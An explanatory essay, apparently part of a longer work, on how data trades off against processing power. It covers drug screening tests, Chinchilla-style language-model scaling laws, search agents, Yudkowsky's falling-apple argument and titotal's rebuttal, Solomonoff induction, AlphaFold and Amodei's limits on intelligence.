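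Suppose a drug succeeds only if its true benefit is in the top 1% of all molecules. With the poorer test, the chosen molecule succeeds about 11% of the time when the laboratory tests 10,000 molecules and 18% when it tests a million. With the better test, the chances are 20% and 34%.

In Scannell and Bosley's model, which uses success rates of this kind, researchers pass every molecule that scores above a threshold, and testing more molecules lets them set the threshold higher. Over much of the range Scannell and Bosley studied, increasing the correlation by 0.1 raised the share of chosen molecules that succeed more than testing ten times as many molecules did. In some cases, it could offset a hundredfold change in the number tested. Testing more molecules helped very little when the correlation was low, and a lot when it was high and good molecules were very rare.

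They also modelled several tests in a row, each passing the top tenth of molecules. With a single test that had a correlation of 0.9 with the final outcome, researchers had to examine 14 molecules for each success. With two tests at 0.7 they needed 33, and with three at 0.6 they needed 70. An extra test could even make the final choices worse if it mostly repeated the first test, perhaps sharing its faults, and was a poor predictor of results in patients.

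Repeating a poor test has the same limit as enlarging a biased survey. Scannell and Bosley distinguish a test's reliability, which is how consistent its results are, from its predictive validity, which is how well those results would match the outcome in patients if there were no sampling error. Repeating the test improves its reliability but not its predictive validity. If a drug cures mice but not people, testing it on ten thousand mice makes researchers more certain that it cures mice, but doesn't show them that it fails in people.

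Scannell and Bosley suggest that costs rose because good tests tend to fall out of use. A test that predicts well leads to good drugs, which leave less reason to study that disease, so researchers are left with diseases for which the tests predict poorly. The model shows that a small fall in average validity could cancel a huge gain in speed, but it doesn't show that validity actually fell. Researchers rarely measure validity directly, since most molecules that fail an early test never reach patients.

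The calculation also depends on the bell curves. If the correlation is only 0.3, most of the highest score among a million molecules comes from the test's errors. If extreme errors are more common than in a bell curve, testing more molecules may add even less. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results.

### What computing can do for a test

Computing power can multiply the number of molecules an agent examines, because a program can score molecules that nobody has made. But each further tenfold increase adds less benefit than the last. If a test's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with benefit, going from one million molecules to ten million adds only about 0.13 to the expected benefit. Raising the correlation to 0.4 would add 0.49 at one million molecules, compared with 0.39 at 10,000. So an agent that can already examine many molecules gains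 more from a better test than a weaker agent does. But better tests may be much harder to get, because checking whether a test predicts benefit in patients usually requires clinical results.

Computing can still improve accuracy, for example by getting more out of existing measurements. Suppose two laboratory tests each have a correlation of 0.3 with benefit and are uncorrelated with each other. The best combination of the two has a correlation of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. Using it to select from 10,000 molecules gives an expected benefit of 1.63, which is better than using one of the tests on a million. If the two tests have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the best combination reaches only 0.35. Under the bell-curve assumption, no further analysis of the same two results can do better than the best combination.

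A program can also replace a laboratory test by predicting its result. Suppose its predictions have a correlation of 0.9 with the laboratory result and are related to benefit in patients only through that result. Their correlation with benefit is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If the program scores a million molecules instead of the 10,000 the laboratory could test, the expected benefit rises from 1.16 to 1.31. But even a program that predicted the laboratory result perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.3 with benefit, because it would reproduce the test's faults.

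A program trained on results from patients could avoid that limit and predict better than the laboratory test does. In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out its requirement for animal tests of some drugs, including antibodies, partly in favour of computer models that predict toxicity. Such a model might outperform the animal tests if it learns from drugs that have already harmed people. It would then rely on observations of the world that doctors made earlier, when they recorded those harms.

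Clinical trials of drugs found with AI have had mixed results. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a molecule against it, rentosertib. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while the 17 on a placebo lost an average of 20. The groups were small and the trial mainly tested safety, so a larger trial is needed to establish how well the drug works.

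Another company, Recursion, uses machine learning to find drugs from images of cells. In May 2025 it dropped a drug for a disease of the blood vessels in the brain because longer follow-up didn't confirm the early signs of benefit. We can't judge from two drugs how often AI picks well. But the result for rentosertib suggests that computing can help choose a promising target as well as search through more molecules, so the accuracy of early tests may not be fixed. Both companies still had to test their drugs in patients to find out whether they had chosen well.

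## Training language models: data against compute

Developers of language models can measure the trade-off between data and compute by training hundreds of small models on different amounts of text, then fitting a formula to the results. This is much faster than measuring a similar trade-off in drug development, where each drug takes years and most fail, so a company seldom learns how much a better test would have helped.

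A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Researchers measure its loss as they do for usable information, but with natural logarithms. Lowering the average loss by 0.08 multiplies the typical probability the model assigns to the right token by e^0.08, or about 1.08.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The researchers described the final loss as

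L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which isn't zero because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The formula is named after Chinchilla, a model that the researchers built to test their conclusions.

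Model size and data have separate terms in the formula for loss, so a larger model lowers the loss by the same amount however much text it is trained on. If we measure performance by loss, the interaction term is therefore zero, and model size and data are separable.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published coefficients (A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28), the model-size term of the loss is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163. Unlimited text would therefore lower the loss about twice as much as unlimited parameters would.

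Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked these coefficients in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered the results of 245 training runs from the colours of the dots in a published graph and fitted the same formula to 240 of them. They left out the other five, which used very little text for the size of the model, because the formula fitted them badly. The table shows what each fit implies for a model of Chinchilla's size and data.

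| Fit | Perfect predictor (E) | Removable with a larger model | Removable with more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 |
| 2022, before rounding | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 |
| 2024 refit | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 |
| 2024 refit with all 245 runs | 1.89 | 0.084 | 0.041 |

The 2022 fit had two faults. The published value of β was rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the trillions. The fitting program also stopped before finding the best coefficients, as the original researchers have confirmed. A separate fit in Muennighoff and colleagues' *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which used results from another collection of web text, gives about 0.08 for both terms.

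In the original fit, more text helps twice as much as a larger model, but in the refit neither helps more. If we include the five excluded runs, model size helps more. Yet the size term is about 0.08 in every fit, and the four fits in the table predict similar total losses for Chinchilla, between 1.92 and 2.01. They differ mainly in how much of the loss they attribute to limited text and how much they treat as irreducible. No run has unlimited text, so researchers have to extrapolate to separate the two. The refit's standard error for E, the irreducible loss, is 0.03, which is 40% of its data term.

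A developer deciding what to do next needs to know the effect of a limited increase, such as a doubling. Doubling the model's size would lower the loss by 0.018 under the published coefficients, and doubling the training text would lower it by 0.029. Under the refit, each would lower it by 0.017. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter under the 2022 fit and about 20 under theirs. Hoffmann and colleagues used the lower ratio for Chinchilla, based on two other methods, which is a good reason to trust the refit more.

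Even a carefully fitted formula can give very uncertain predictions. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other coefficients that match the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extended the predictions to 300 times the computing of the largest run. Equally good fits gave estimates of the computing needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of this difference comes from imperfect fitting, which better software can fix. But in an artificial example, the estimates from two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

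### Why data and computing don't separate

Model size isn't the same as computing. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, because the computer has to process every token with every parameter. Learning from more text therefore takes more computing, even if the model stays the same size. With a fixed budget of C operations, D is C/6N, and the loss becomes

E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β.

A larger model now lowers the second term but raises the third, because the developer has enough compute to train on only a smaller amount of text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best balance between model size and amount of text from this equation. When α and β are about equal, the best number of tokens per parameter is nearly the same for every compute budget.

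Chinchilla showed the benefit of a better balance between model size and training data. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text, using about the same amount of compute. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Chinchilla's training took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The table uses the 2024 refit to show the lowest loss a developer could reach with that much compute and with 100 times as much, if training uses each token at most once.

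| | 1.4 trillion tokens available | 14 trillion tokens available |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's computing | 1.974 | 1.974 |
| 100 times as much | 1.909 | 1.886 |

The extra text lowers the loss by 0.023 for the developer with more computing but has no value for the developer with less, whose best choice is to use only about 1.3 trillion tokens. Text and computing are therefore complements here, even though text and model size are separable in the same formula. The figure of 1.909 is probably too low, because it comes from applying the formula to a model with 7 trillion parameters and only 0.2 tokens per parameter, a kind of run that the formula fits badly. A higher figure would make the interaction term larger.

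Model size and text may not be quite separable either. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on about 400 training runs. If the formula is right, the benefit of a slightly larger model shouldn't depend on the amount of text. They found that it did throughout the range they studied, and that increasing both usually lowered the loss by more than the two separate gains combined. They propose

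L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k,

which is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1. If k is between 0 and 1, size and text are complements. For example, suppose k is 0.5 and each term in the brackets is 1. Halving one term lowers the loss by 0.19 and halving both lowers it by 0.41, which is about 0.04 more than twice as much.

On models larger than those used for fitting, the new formula cut the average error from 1.48% to 0.47% on one dataset and from 0.83% to 0.39% on another. The Chinchilla formula did worst when a model had far too much or too little text for its size. But Videau and colleagues found that the benefit of enlarging a model depends much more on its current size than on the amount of text. The Chinchilla formula is therefore a fair approximation for balanced models, but it assumes separability, so its good fit does not prove that separability holds.

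### When the text runs out

The computing power used to train language models grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows about 3%, according to figures in Kim, Kotha and colleagues' *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). Developers who run out of new text can use their remaining computing power to train on the same text repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that Muennighoff and colleagues found up to four passes almost as good as new text. They also found that further passes soon added little.

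Repetition can also cause overfitting, in which a network trained too often on the same text starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, the loss falls with every pass, but they had removed most of the runs that overfitted before fitting the formula.

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing. They used only 200 million tokens so that they could use far more computing than developers normally would on that much text. With standard methods, the loss fell to 3.75, then rose if they added more passes over the text or more parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

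They then strengthened weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small and so discourages memorising, to about 30 times the usual level. With this change, the loss fell steadily as models grew, and they estimated its value for an infinitely large model. They also trained several models separately on the same text and combined their predictions, which is called ensembling. The last column of the table shows how much text the standard method would need to match each loss.

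| Method | Lowest loss | Equivalent text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Stronger weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 460 million tokens |
| Stronger weight decay and ensembling, both unlimited | 3.17 | 1.03 billion tokens |

Unlimited computing could therefore make a given amount of text as useful for training as about 5.2 times as much text. That figure is an extrapolation, but an ensemble of five trained models achieved a factor of 3.75.

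More computing stopped helping once the loss reached 3.17. The curves suggest that with unlimited text the loss would be about 1.9, so unlimited computing removed a little under a third of the avoidable loss. Removing the rest would take more text or a better way of learning from it. The limit depends on the method, since the loss would have stopped falling at 3.43 if the only change had been to make one model larger.

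The curves also suggest that the factor of five stays roughly constant as the amount of text grows. The improvement in loss shrinks, because each doubling of the text matters less, and with eight times as much text it would fall from 0.58 to about 0.36. Text and computing are therefore substitutes in this range, whereas they were complements for a developer who lacked the computing to use more text. As search power grew, the hint for the safe followed the same pattern.

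Kim and colleagues also tested their methods on mathematics. They took an existing model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on mathematical text. The table shows its average score on three tests.

| | 4 billion tokens | 73 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| Improved training, eight models | 40.6% | Not tested |

Improved training on 4 billion tokens helped slightly more than adding another 69 billion tokens. Without a result for the improved training on the larger collection, we can't tell whether it would have helped as much there.

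Later papers have found other ways to get more from repeated text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports gains from updating the network after smaller batches of text and combining the documents into new sequences on each pass. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that older formulas treat a repeated token as new, and proposes one that doesn't. These improvements come from better algorithms, which count as processing power, so they let processing replace more data.

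### Synthetic and selected text

Computing power can also be used to produce training material by having a model write text. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters, had it generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original and generated text. The new model had a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best single model trained on the original text alone. This is as low as the loss they expected from an infinitely large model trained without generated text.

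The generated text came from a model that had seen only the original 200 million tokens, so by the data processing inequality it can't carry more information about the world than they do. The improvement came from using the original text better, possibly because the second model combines what the first one learned with what it learns itself, like a small ensemble. Kim and colleagues mixed in the original text because earlier studies had found that models trained on generated text can get worse.

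Generated text can give a model new information if it draws on data that the model wasn't trained on. A model trained on a large library could write a textbook for a model trained on very little text. The textbook would work like new data for the second model, although no one had made any new observations.

The choice of text matters as well as the amount. D counts tokens but doesn't measure their accuracy, relevance or structure. Epiplexity is meant to measure structure. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 DeepSeek study, which found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality text. Developers with good text should therefore use more of their compute to train larger models. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiment, standard training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text raised the average score from 24.3% to 30.6%. They didn't compare this with training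 on 4 billion tokens of ordinary text, so we can't say how much of the gain came from the choice of mathematical text.

### Reasoning and searching in finished models

A trained model can improve its answers by reasoning for longer or by looking things up. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 830 difficult questions using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People had checked that the collection contained the evidence for every answer. Each model searched with either a simple tool that matches words or a better one that uses a neural network to match meanings. Here are the results for three OpenAI models.

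| | Simple search | Better search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 points |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 points |

Better search helped GPT-4.1 by 6.6 percentage points more than it helped GPT-5 (an interaction term of −6.6), so a better model and better search are substitutes between those two models. Better search helped o3 and GPT-5 by almost the same amount, so there the two are almost exactly separable. The first result reverses when measured by the share of mistakes removed, because better search removed 24% of GPT-4.1's mistakes and 32% of GPT-5's. An agent that earns the same amount for each right answer should use percentage points.

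The experiment only partly separates information from processing. Both search tools had the same documents, so the better tool's advantage came from processing them better. GPT-5 also made more than twice as many searches as GPT-4.1, so the better model found more information.

The same problem arises when researchers vary how long one model reasons. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) ran GPT-OSS-20B at several levels of effort, on the same collection and on versions with documents in other languages. The model made about 2 searches per question at low effort and more than 26 at high effort. More effort improved accuracy on every version. But high effort with the foreign-language documents achieved only about the same accuracy as low effort with the originals, despite more than 14 times as many searches. Reasoning and searching for longer could therefore make up for less accessible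 documents, but very inefficiently. This match in accuracy doesn't show whether extra effort helps more with the original documents or with the foreign-language ones.

*AgentTTS* (2025) varied the amount of compute that models used to answer questions at three levels of search quality. The best amount depended on the quality of the search results, so a developer can't choose one without considering the other. Beyond that amount, more compute often added little or made the answers worse.

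People can also substitute better information for careful reasoning. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people answering questions about a collection of documents sometimes overlooked a "not" or mistook the person who signed a document for the one who approved it. These errors almost disappeared when people were looking at the right part of the document.

Accurate documents may add little when a model has already learned the answer in training. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested 12 systems, including two models at three levels of reasoning effort, and replaced their search tool with one that produced documents of controlled relevance, accuracy and apparent trustworthiness. The systems answered many of the easier questions correctly even when every document was wrong. But several also gave confident answers based on sources with obvious signs of being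 unreliable.

More searching doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the most accurate model got 74% of questions right with a median of 14 searches, and the least accurate got 38% right with a median of 33. Weaker models may search more because they are struggling, so this doesn't show that searching hurt them. Changing the search limit for the same model is a better test. When *K-BrowseComp* (2026) raised the limit from 10 to 20, one model's accuracy fell by 1 percentage point and another's rose by 4.

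*NoteVQA* (2026) compared one model's answers to 252 questions about images with and without search. Searching corrected 33 wrong answers but made 28 right answers wrong, for a net gain of five. In many of the failures, the model settled on a wrong idea early and then looked only for evidence that supported it. A model that tested its first idea properly might have kept most of the corrections and avoided many of the new mistakes, in which case search and good judgement would each make the other more valuable.

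These experiments gave mixed results on whether better information helps weak or strong models more, as did those with AI forecasters and the news. Better documents help a weak model more when they replace reasoning that a strong model can do for itself, and help a strong model more when finding or judging them takes skill.

### From loss to usefulness

Most of these training results concern loss, which is an average over all tokens, including many that hardly matter. A medical answer may contain hundreds of ordinary words and one dose. A model that gets better at predicting only the ordinary words has a lower loss but gives no better advice. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, models with lower loss made fewer mistakes on three simple tests, but test scores don't measure utility directly either.

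The result of the separability test can depend on whether value is measured by loss or by success at a task. Under the 2024 refit, Chinchilla's loss is 1.974. Doubling the model's size lowers the loss to 1.956, doubling its training text lowers it to 1.957, and doing both lowers it to 1.940, so the two gains add up, apart from rounding. Suppose that a task is worth 100 if the loss is below 1.95 and nothing otherwise. Either improvement alone is worth nothing, but both together are worth 100, so they are complements for an agent that cares only about this task.

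A superintelligent agent might also learn quite differently from these models. The formula describes a particular kind of network. Even for similar networks, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew between the models used to fit it and the models it predicted. Kim and colleagues lowered their limit just by changing the learning method, and we don't know how much further a much better learner could lower it.

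No learner could get below E by predicting text only from the words that come before it. An agent that could also see the author's notes, or repeat the experiment the author was describing, might predict the next word much better.

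## Physics from a falling apple: what a superintelligence could infer from little data

Today's language models learn from trillions of words, but a much better learner might need far less data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made an extreme version of this claim in *That Alien Message* (2008). He wrote that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He added that it might guess the theory from one frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

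Most of the essay is a story. In a world where Einsteins are common, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and each change carries one bit. After about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, the changes stop for ten years. Scientists work out that the bits form a picture, which either shows objects in a five-dimensional space or records a cellular automaton. After years of analysis they still can't tell which, but the first 128 bits of a second picture settle the question in favour of the five-dimensional space. The third picture forces them to revise their physics in a major way, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

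The argument behind the story is that probability theory limits what anyone can learn from data, but the limit is very high. On average, one bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining probability, so 20 bits could at best single out one theory from about a million equally likely ones. If a law of physics takes 1,000 bits to write down, 1,000 perfectly informative bits could single it out from every other candidate of that length. Each picture in the story has over 4,000 times as many bits. Yudkowsky accepts that repeated or irrelevant bits add nothing, but he thinks that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently.

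### Thinking of a theory and having reason to believe it

An agent could come up with general relativity without favouring it over other theories. It could also favour the theory without being sure enough to rely on it, for example when building something that would fail if the theory were wrong.

Yudkowsky claims only that the agent would think of general relativity, and allows that Newton's theory might still seem more probable. Thinking of a theory takes processing power more than data. Bernhard Riemann worked out the necessary geometry about 60 years before Einstein used it, so an agent good enough at mathematics could write down the equations before seeing any frames of the falling apple. The frames would only have to be consistent with those equations.

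titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied in 2023 that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce Newton's equations, but we wouldn't say that it had deduced them. He takes Yudkowsky to mean that the agent would give Newton's theory a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a fairly high one after a single frame each of apple and grass. He argues that it could do neither.

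In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but the attraction between two falling apples is too weak to see in a video. If each apple has a mass of 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, this would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre. (titotal gives about a tenth of this distance because he didn't divide the force by the apple's mass, but his argument doesn't depend on it.) A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a specially built balance and protection from even slight draughts.

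The camera records that things fall, but this has many possible explanations. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the agent has to suppose that something off-screen is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. Some readers replied that any intelligent agent would expect the world to extend beyond the frame, so a planet isn't such a strange idea. The spaceship explanation also helps the case for general relativity as much as it hurts it, because Einstein built the theory on the principle that nobody in a small closed room could tell gravity from steady acceleration.

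Other readers thought the agent should study the light in the picture, since the theory of light led Einstein to relativity. But a webcam records only three numbers for each pixel, the amounts of light that pass through red, green and blue filters. Many different mixtures of wavelengths give the same three numbers, so the camera discards most of the information about the light that a physicist would want.

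titotal also revealed that the apple and grass in his own illustrations were computer graphics, made with software that included neither theory of gravity. An agent that saw only a few frames would have to consider that its whole world might be a simulation with simplified physics. Someone answered that the artists must have copied real apples and grass. That's probably true, but the agent would then have to work out which features came from the real world and which from the artists.

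### Seven parts in ten billion

Newton's and Einstein's theories predict almost the same fall. At the Earth's surface, they differ by a fraction of about

GM/(Rc²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or 7 parts in 10 billion, where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. If the apple's path is 1,000 pixels long, one pixel is a thousandth of it. The difference between the theories is about 1.4 million times smaller than that.

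Averaging many frames wouldn't help much. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent measurements. Even if each frame independently measured the acceleration to one part in a thousand, the agent would need about 2 trillion frames to make the error as small as the difference between the theories. At 30 frames a second, that is more than 2,000 years of video. Averaging also wouldn't remove any error that all the frames share, such as a slight distortion in the lens.

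Even a perfect measurement of the acceleration wouldn't be enough to decide between the two theories. The agent doesn't know the Earth's mass, so it could make either theory fit by assuming a slightly different mass.

Even if the agent knew the mass, one measurement would shift the odds towards the correct theory by only about 0.72d² bits on average, where d is the difference between the predictions divided by the measurement error. Here d is 7 × 10⁻⁷, so the shift is less than a trillionth of a bit. An agent that favours one of the two theories after watching the apple must therefore have favoured it before, most likely because it believes simpler theories are more probable.

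It isn't obvious whether Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity is simpler. titotal argued in the discussion that Newton's takes fewer symbols to write and much less work to simulate. A reader objected that ease of simulation is different from simplicity. A programmer who simulates an apple has to round off its position, but doesn't conclude that real positions are rounded. Einstein's equations are also short for anyone who already knows the geometry of curved space.

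titotal then accepted that general relativity might be the simplest theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but pointed out that an agent with three frames doesn't know those things. I​t would have to get them from other data. Einstein also needed other data. He spent over a year on equations that were wrong, and one thing that showed him his mistake was that they gave the wrong figure for Mercury's orbit. That orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century (a little over a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts.

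So Yudkowsky's claim holds if it means only that the agent would think of general relativity and have no reason to drop it. But three frames couldn't justify relying on the theory. Suppose an agent gives general relativity a 10% chance and Newton's theory 90%, and has to build a satellite navigation system. The system is worth 100 if the agent sets its clocks by the right theory and nothing otherwise. (In reality, ignoring relativity would add errors of about 11 km a day.) The agent should use Newton's theory, which gives the system an expected value of 90. Putting a test clock in orbit first would show which theory is right and guarantee a system worth 100, so the test is worth 10, while another million frames of the apple would be worth nothing.

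### An agent that considers every program

Yudkowsky measures human scientists against a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) is an accessible account of it. The method treats everything the agent has observed as a string of bits. It gives each program of length L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count for more. The agent discards programs whose output doesn't match its observations, then predicts the next bit by combining the predictions of the remaining programs in proportion to their weights.

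For example, suppose only two programs remain. One is 3 bits long and predicts a 1, and the other is 5 bits long and predicts a 0. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent assigns an 80% probability to a 1.

Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the process that really produces the observations. This process may involve chance, in which case the program gives probabilities. Let M be the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives to the next bit being a 1, and let μ be the true probability. Then the total expected squared error, over an endless series of predictions, has a limit:

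Σ E[(M − μ)²] ≤ K ln 2 / 2.

*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives the bound with this factor of a half. Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound twice as large because they add up the errors for both possible values of the bit. They also include a constant that depends on the programming language.

If K is 1,000, the limit is about 347. A prediction of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 when the right answer is certain, so this predictor could make fewer than 1,400 predictions that bad, however long it ran. That number is less than a thousandth of the number of bits in one picture from Yudkowsky's story. This agent has already considered every program, so better processing is worth nothing to it and only information still has value, as for the ideal agent of decision theory.

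K is the length of a program that produces the video, and that program has to describe the Earth, the apple, the camera and the direction the camera points, as well as the laws of physics. These details could easily take far more bits than the laws. A program with stranger laws but a simpler description of the camera might be shorter overall, and the predictor would then rank it higher.

A related bound covers the errors that remain after n observations. It depends mainly on the length of the shortest program for the true process that can refer to those observations. In Rathmanner and Hutter's example, a sequence repeats one complicated image that takes about a million bits to describe. The bound starts in the hundreds of thousands but is very small after one image, because "repeat that image" is a short program. They describe this as a measure of how valuable the past is for learning the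 future. It measures the value of data by the errors avoided, for an agent with unlimited processing power.

None of these bounds guarantees that the agent will find the right laws, because they only cover predictions of the same stream of observations. If two theories produce the same pixels, the observations never change their relative odds, and favoring the wrong theory causes no prediction errors. The agent could therefore predict falling apples almost perfectly and still be wrong about clocks in orbit.

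The bounds also require the whole sequence to come from a process that a program can describe. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study sequences in which only some bits follow a rule. In 00 11 00 00 11, for example, the second bit of each pair copies the first, but the first could be anything. Earlier work had shown that the predictor's errors on the bits fixed by such a rule approach zero, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some rules the sum of these errors is infinite. The sum of their squares is finite, but the bound they prove on it grows exponentially with the length of the rule's program, instead of in proportion to it. An agent trying to find a law of motion in a video full of wind and leaves could face a similar problem, because a program that accounted for every leaf would be enormous.

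### Why no machine can be this predictor

Some programs run forever without producing the next bit, and no general method can identify all of them, so no machine can calculate Solomonoff's probabilities exactly.

No predictor that a machine can run has the same guarantee as Solomonoff's method. For any such predictor, there is a program that runs it and outputs whichever next bit the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor then has a squared error of at least 0.25 on every bit, so its total error grows without limit. Yet the program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so Solomonoff's method would have a limited total error on the same sequence.

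The number of programs is another obstacle. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Like human scientists, a superintelligence would have to find good theories without checking every program.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how much extra error a near-ideal predictor can make. Suppose the predictor's average loss is within η bits of the ideal predictor's, with simpler environments weighted more heavily, as in Solomonoff induction. Its extra squared error, averaged with the same weights, is then at most roughly η. But in a particular environment whose shortest program is K bits long, the extra error can be roughly η × 2ᴷ. If η is 0.001, this is about 1,000 for K = 20, and for K = 1,000 it is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

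The two results differ so much because a predictor can fail completely in rare situations with little effect on its average performance. Li and Teng construct one that matches the ideal until a certain unlikely sequence appears, then treats a long series of predictable bits as coin tosses. An agent's first encounter with an unfamiliar kind of physics could be such a situation. Training can reduce the danger. If no environment is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the approximation adds an average error of at most roughly log C + Cη, so developers have a reason to include plenty of rare but important problems in training.

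Solomonoff's bound therefore shows how much an agent could learn with unlimited computing. A finite machine might learn far less, as with the encrypted letter. Yudkowsky says he would bet against a superintelligence approaching this limit, though not at extreme odds. His argument requires only a large gap between people and the best possible finite machine, but neither the bound nor the story shows how large that gap is.

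### AlphaFold and the known proteins

In protein research, better processing has extracted far more from existing data. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and this shape strongly affects what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shape from the chain. In a 2020 contest that used newly measured shapes, many of its predictions were about as accurate as experimental results.

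The first version of AlphaFold had won the same contest in 2018 with much less accurate predictions. Both versions learned from a public database of known protein shapes, which hadn't grown enough between the contests to explain the improvement. The two contests used different test proteins, so the comparison isn't exact, but better methods clearly account for most of the gain. This supports Yudkowsky's view that scientists leave a lot of information unused.

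But the database contained about 170,000 shapes, which experimenters had been collecting since 1971. AlphaFold also used the chains of many more proteins whose shapes were unknown, and it tends to do worse on proteins with few known relatives. The improved method would have been worthless without known shapes to learn from, so the method and the data are complements. The contest's organisers also needed new experiments to check the predictions.

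An agent with unlimited computing power might not have needed the database. If it knew the relevant physics, it could in principle calculate how most proteins fold. The known shapes would only save it computation, as records of human Go games would for a player with enough time to work out the whole game. AlphaFold had no practical way to do that calculation, so it needed the experimental data.

### How far people are from the limit

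Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asks what limits the benefit of further intelligence. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, where hiring more doesn't help much if there aren't enough planes. He lists five things that could play the part of the planes:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
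- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not help much except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much further ahead.
- Laws, customs and the need to avoid harming people restrict what an agent can do.
- The laws of physics set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

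Amodei thinks biology is limited more by the quality of its data than by the quantity, because few measurements isolate one effect from the thousands of others in a cell.

Yet he also thinks that scientists miss a lot. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that uses part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Some of those years went into experiments on how the system works, so slow thinking doesn't explain the whole delay.

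A more sceptical conjecture, quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, is that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Becoming more intelligent would then be like making a ball rounder. Once the ball is round enough, further work hardly changes it. On this view, clever people haven't quite reached the limit, and machines could have advantages in speed and memory. Yudkowsky thinks people are nowhere near the limit.

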